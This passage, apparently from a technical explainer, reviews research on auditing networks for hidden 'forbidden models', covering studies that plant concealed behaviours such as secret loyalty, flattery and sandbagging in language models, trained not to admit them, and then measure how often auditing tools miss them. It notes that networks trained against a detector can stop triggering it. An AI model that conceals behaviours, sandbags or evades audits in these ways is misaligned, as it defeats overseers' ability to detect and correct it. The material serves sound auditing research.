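In larger exercises, researchers plant a property in a language model, and people or AI agents try to find it. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models, each with 2 billion weights, to follow hidden decision rules. For example, a model might be given ten attributes of a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on one to four of them. An AI agent saw the model's decisions on ten cases, sometimes with the output of one inspection tool, and had to predict the model's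 decisions on 90 others.

Some models had learned to explain their real rule, some to explain a false one, and some had learned no explanation. When a model explained its real rule, asking it worked at least as well as any inspection tool. In the other two groups, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each attribute raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Three other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit:

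- the *logit lens*, which treats a middle layer as though it were the last and lists the words it would produce
- *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many simpler features
- circuit tracing, which maps how features affect one another

Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the unsuccessful tools mostly picked up which attributes were present and their values, and picked up much less about which attributes the model used.

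An inspection tool can provably raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information its output gives about the model's decision beyond what the auditor learns from questioning the model. If questioning already reveals everything, *I* is zero and the tool adds nothing. An auditor who wants to test inspection tools therefore needs planted examples that questioning alone does not expose.

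In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. They also trained the versions not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent talked to each version, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about what the behaviour was. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

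| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model that sets up varied prompts for the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes varied first words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
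| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but on the hardest groups the agent did slightly worse with them than with no tool. Averaged over tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations.

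Some misses were the agent's fault. It never used the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it. In one case, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and failed to work out the behaviour. A miss rate therefore measures the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results.

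The ranking of the tools may not hold when auditing for a forbidden model. All 14 behaviours affect what a model writes, at least in some situations, so generating many varied prompts is a good way to find them. But a forbidden model of riders might only make a timetable slightly better, which varied prompts might not reveal. Every version in the collection had a planted behaviour, so the exercise measured misses but not false alarms.

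The UK AI Security Institute measured both in a contest between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two were *sandbagging*, meaning they hid some of their abilities. The other three were not, but could have distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditing team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each of the others, and support its findings with clear evidence.

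After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the one they had missed but were still wrong about three of the five models.

Training on a single correct answer was the most useful technique. It always restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. The two games involved only ten models, so Taylor and colleagues give no detection rates. Even if the auditors had found both sandbagging models at once, they could have concluded only that the miss rate was below 78%.

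### Do planted structures resemble natural ones?

A miss rate measured on planted examples is useful only if ordinary training would produce similar structures. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a large difference between the two. They studied 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model on random web text before and after this training and averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens. The change revealed the subject even though the text was unrelated to it.

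An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject for 91% of the models after at most five questions. The best agent without it did so for 39%, with up to 50 questions. But mixing unrelated text into the extra training mostly removed the traces, and the kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or none. A test that depends on such traces would find most planted examples but might miss a forbidden model that formed gradually during the main training.

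In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three habits by seven methods, producing 61 models in total. One habit was to mention submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often, but the models still differed greatly in how easily four inspection tools could detect the habit.

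Their most realistic method worked the habit into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which often made the habit harder to detect than adding it afterwards. The habit was usually much harder still to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. No other ranking of the methods held across habits, tools and types of model.

Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that planting the rule had damaged them. The models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model on general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

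Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by averaging the weights from before and after planting:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁.

Here *W*₀ is the original model and *W*₁ is the one with the planted behaviour. The behaviour has its full strength at *q* = 1 and is gone at *q* = 0. The researcher looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and restores most of the general ability.

Planting a forbidden model can make it easier or harder to detect, so the miss rate for planted examples could be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones. The safest course is to plant the same forbidden model in several ways and report the highest miss rate. A network trained against a detector may also stop triggering it while still containing the forbidden model, so a miss rate measured on other networks would not apply to it.

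### From a miss rate to a probability

To interpret a clean result, the auditor also needs a *prior*, the probability before the test that the suspect contains a forbidden model. If the prior is π, the test finds a share *s* of forbidden models and its false alarm rate is *f*, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the prior probability that a network contains a disguised version of the forbidden model is 20%, and the test's false alarm rate is 5%. Of 1,000 such networks, 800 don't contain the model, and 760 of those get a clean result. The rest of the calculation depends on how many of the 200 that do contain it the test misses.

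| Share of forbidden models found | Guilty networks with a clean result | Probability of a forbidden model after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2.6% |
| 58% | 84 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 140 | 15.6% |
| 22.2% | 156 | 17.0% |

The second row uses the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, and the fourth uses the success rate on its hardest group of models. If an audit for forbidden models did no better than the fourth row, a clean result would barely change the auditor's estimate of whether the network contains one.

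An auditor who has found all 60 planted examples can assume that the test finds 95% of forbidden models only if those models resemble the planted ones. Suppose half of the forbidden models that the suspect might contain resemble them, and the test finds 30% of the others. It then finds 62.5% overall, and a clean result leaves a 9% probability that the suspect contains a forbidden model. Nearly all of that probability comes from models unlike the planted ones, so planting more examples like those already used would barely reduce it.

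The false alarm rate has little effect on the probability of a forbidden model after a clean result. If the rate rose from 5% to 20%, the 2.6% in the first row would become 3.0%. After a hit, the same increase would lower the probability from 82% to 53%. The prior affects the probability in both cases, and an auditor usually has to guess it. With a prior of 50%, the probability after a clean result from the test in the first row would be 9.5%.

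### How hard the search is

Better algorithms might reduce the miss rate, but efficient ones have limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of finding a *circuit*, a set of units that can reproduce some of a network's behaviour on its own. Their results cover plain stacks of layers like the toy planner. In the table, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

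| Task | Result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer on one input | No fast algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| Find one that gives the network's answer on every input | No fast algorithm, and no fast translation into the one-input problem | P ≠ NP for the first part, and NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ for the second |
| Do either when the network is shallow and the circuit is small | Still no efficient algorithm | FPT ≠ W[1] |
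| Find a circuit of any size for one input, and one unit it cannot do without | A fast algorithm exists | None |

P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains all problems with easily checked solutions, along with others thought to be harder.

FPT ≠ W[1] concerns searches for something small. A layer of 100 units contains about 75 million groups of five units, and a layer of 4,000 contains about 8.5 million billion. For larger groups, the number grows even faster as the layer gets wider. FPT ≠ W[1] assumes that for some searches no method can avoid this kind of growth. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. One standard reason to believe it was that it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve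 a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The results in the third row have lost that support, but FPT ≠ W[1] may still be true, and they hold if it is. The results that assume only P ≠ NP never depended on the hypothesis.

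An auditor can still quickly find every unit that is high on days when riders switch and low on all other days, by checking the units one at a time. This search finds *p* in Code 1 but not in Code 2. The auditor can also check a short list of suspected units for backups that take over from one another, by switching off each combination of units in turn. This is practical for twenty units, which have about a million combinations.

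All the hardness results describe the worst case. They rule out a fast algorithm that works on every network, but the networks that training produces may be easier cases. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that fail on new inputs. The results also concern sets of whole units, while a forbidden model may be spread across many units that also have other functions. An auditor therefore can't calculate a test's miss rate from these theorems and has to measure it.

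### Where the domain ends

To measure misses and false alarms, somebody must decide which control networks contain a forbidden model. That is easy when the forbidden variable is *p*, but much harder when the ban covers "human psychology". For example, a planner that runs extra trains at eight in the morning has learned something about commuters, which Kumar and Garrabrant would call an implicit human model.

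If the ban covers knowledge of when people travel, every useful planner violates it, and the auditor has no planner that complies on which to measure false alarms. If the ban permits that knowledge, someone has to explain why it doesn't also permit knowledge of when they switch lines.

Paired inputs don't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues could change a patient's sex in a written case without changing the other details, but an auditor can't remove people from the demand for trains without removing the demand.

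A ban would be easier to audit if it specified a list of variables and a level of accuracy instead of naming a subject. For example, it might forbid anything in the planner from predicting line-switching better than a simple formula based on delays and passenger counts. An auditor can test this by comparing a probe's predictions with the formula's. But the list will omit any variable that nobody thought of, and the choice of formula determines how much knowledge of riders the ban allows.

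The people who wrote the ban could also label the control networks before testing starts. Suppose two of them label 100 networks and disagree about ten. Each test result for those ten will contradict one person's label, so at least one person will count five or more errors. The auditor should report such borderline networks separately, because a better test could not remove these errors, and the two people would have to agree on what the ban means.
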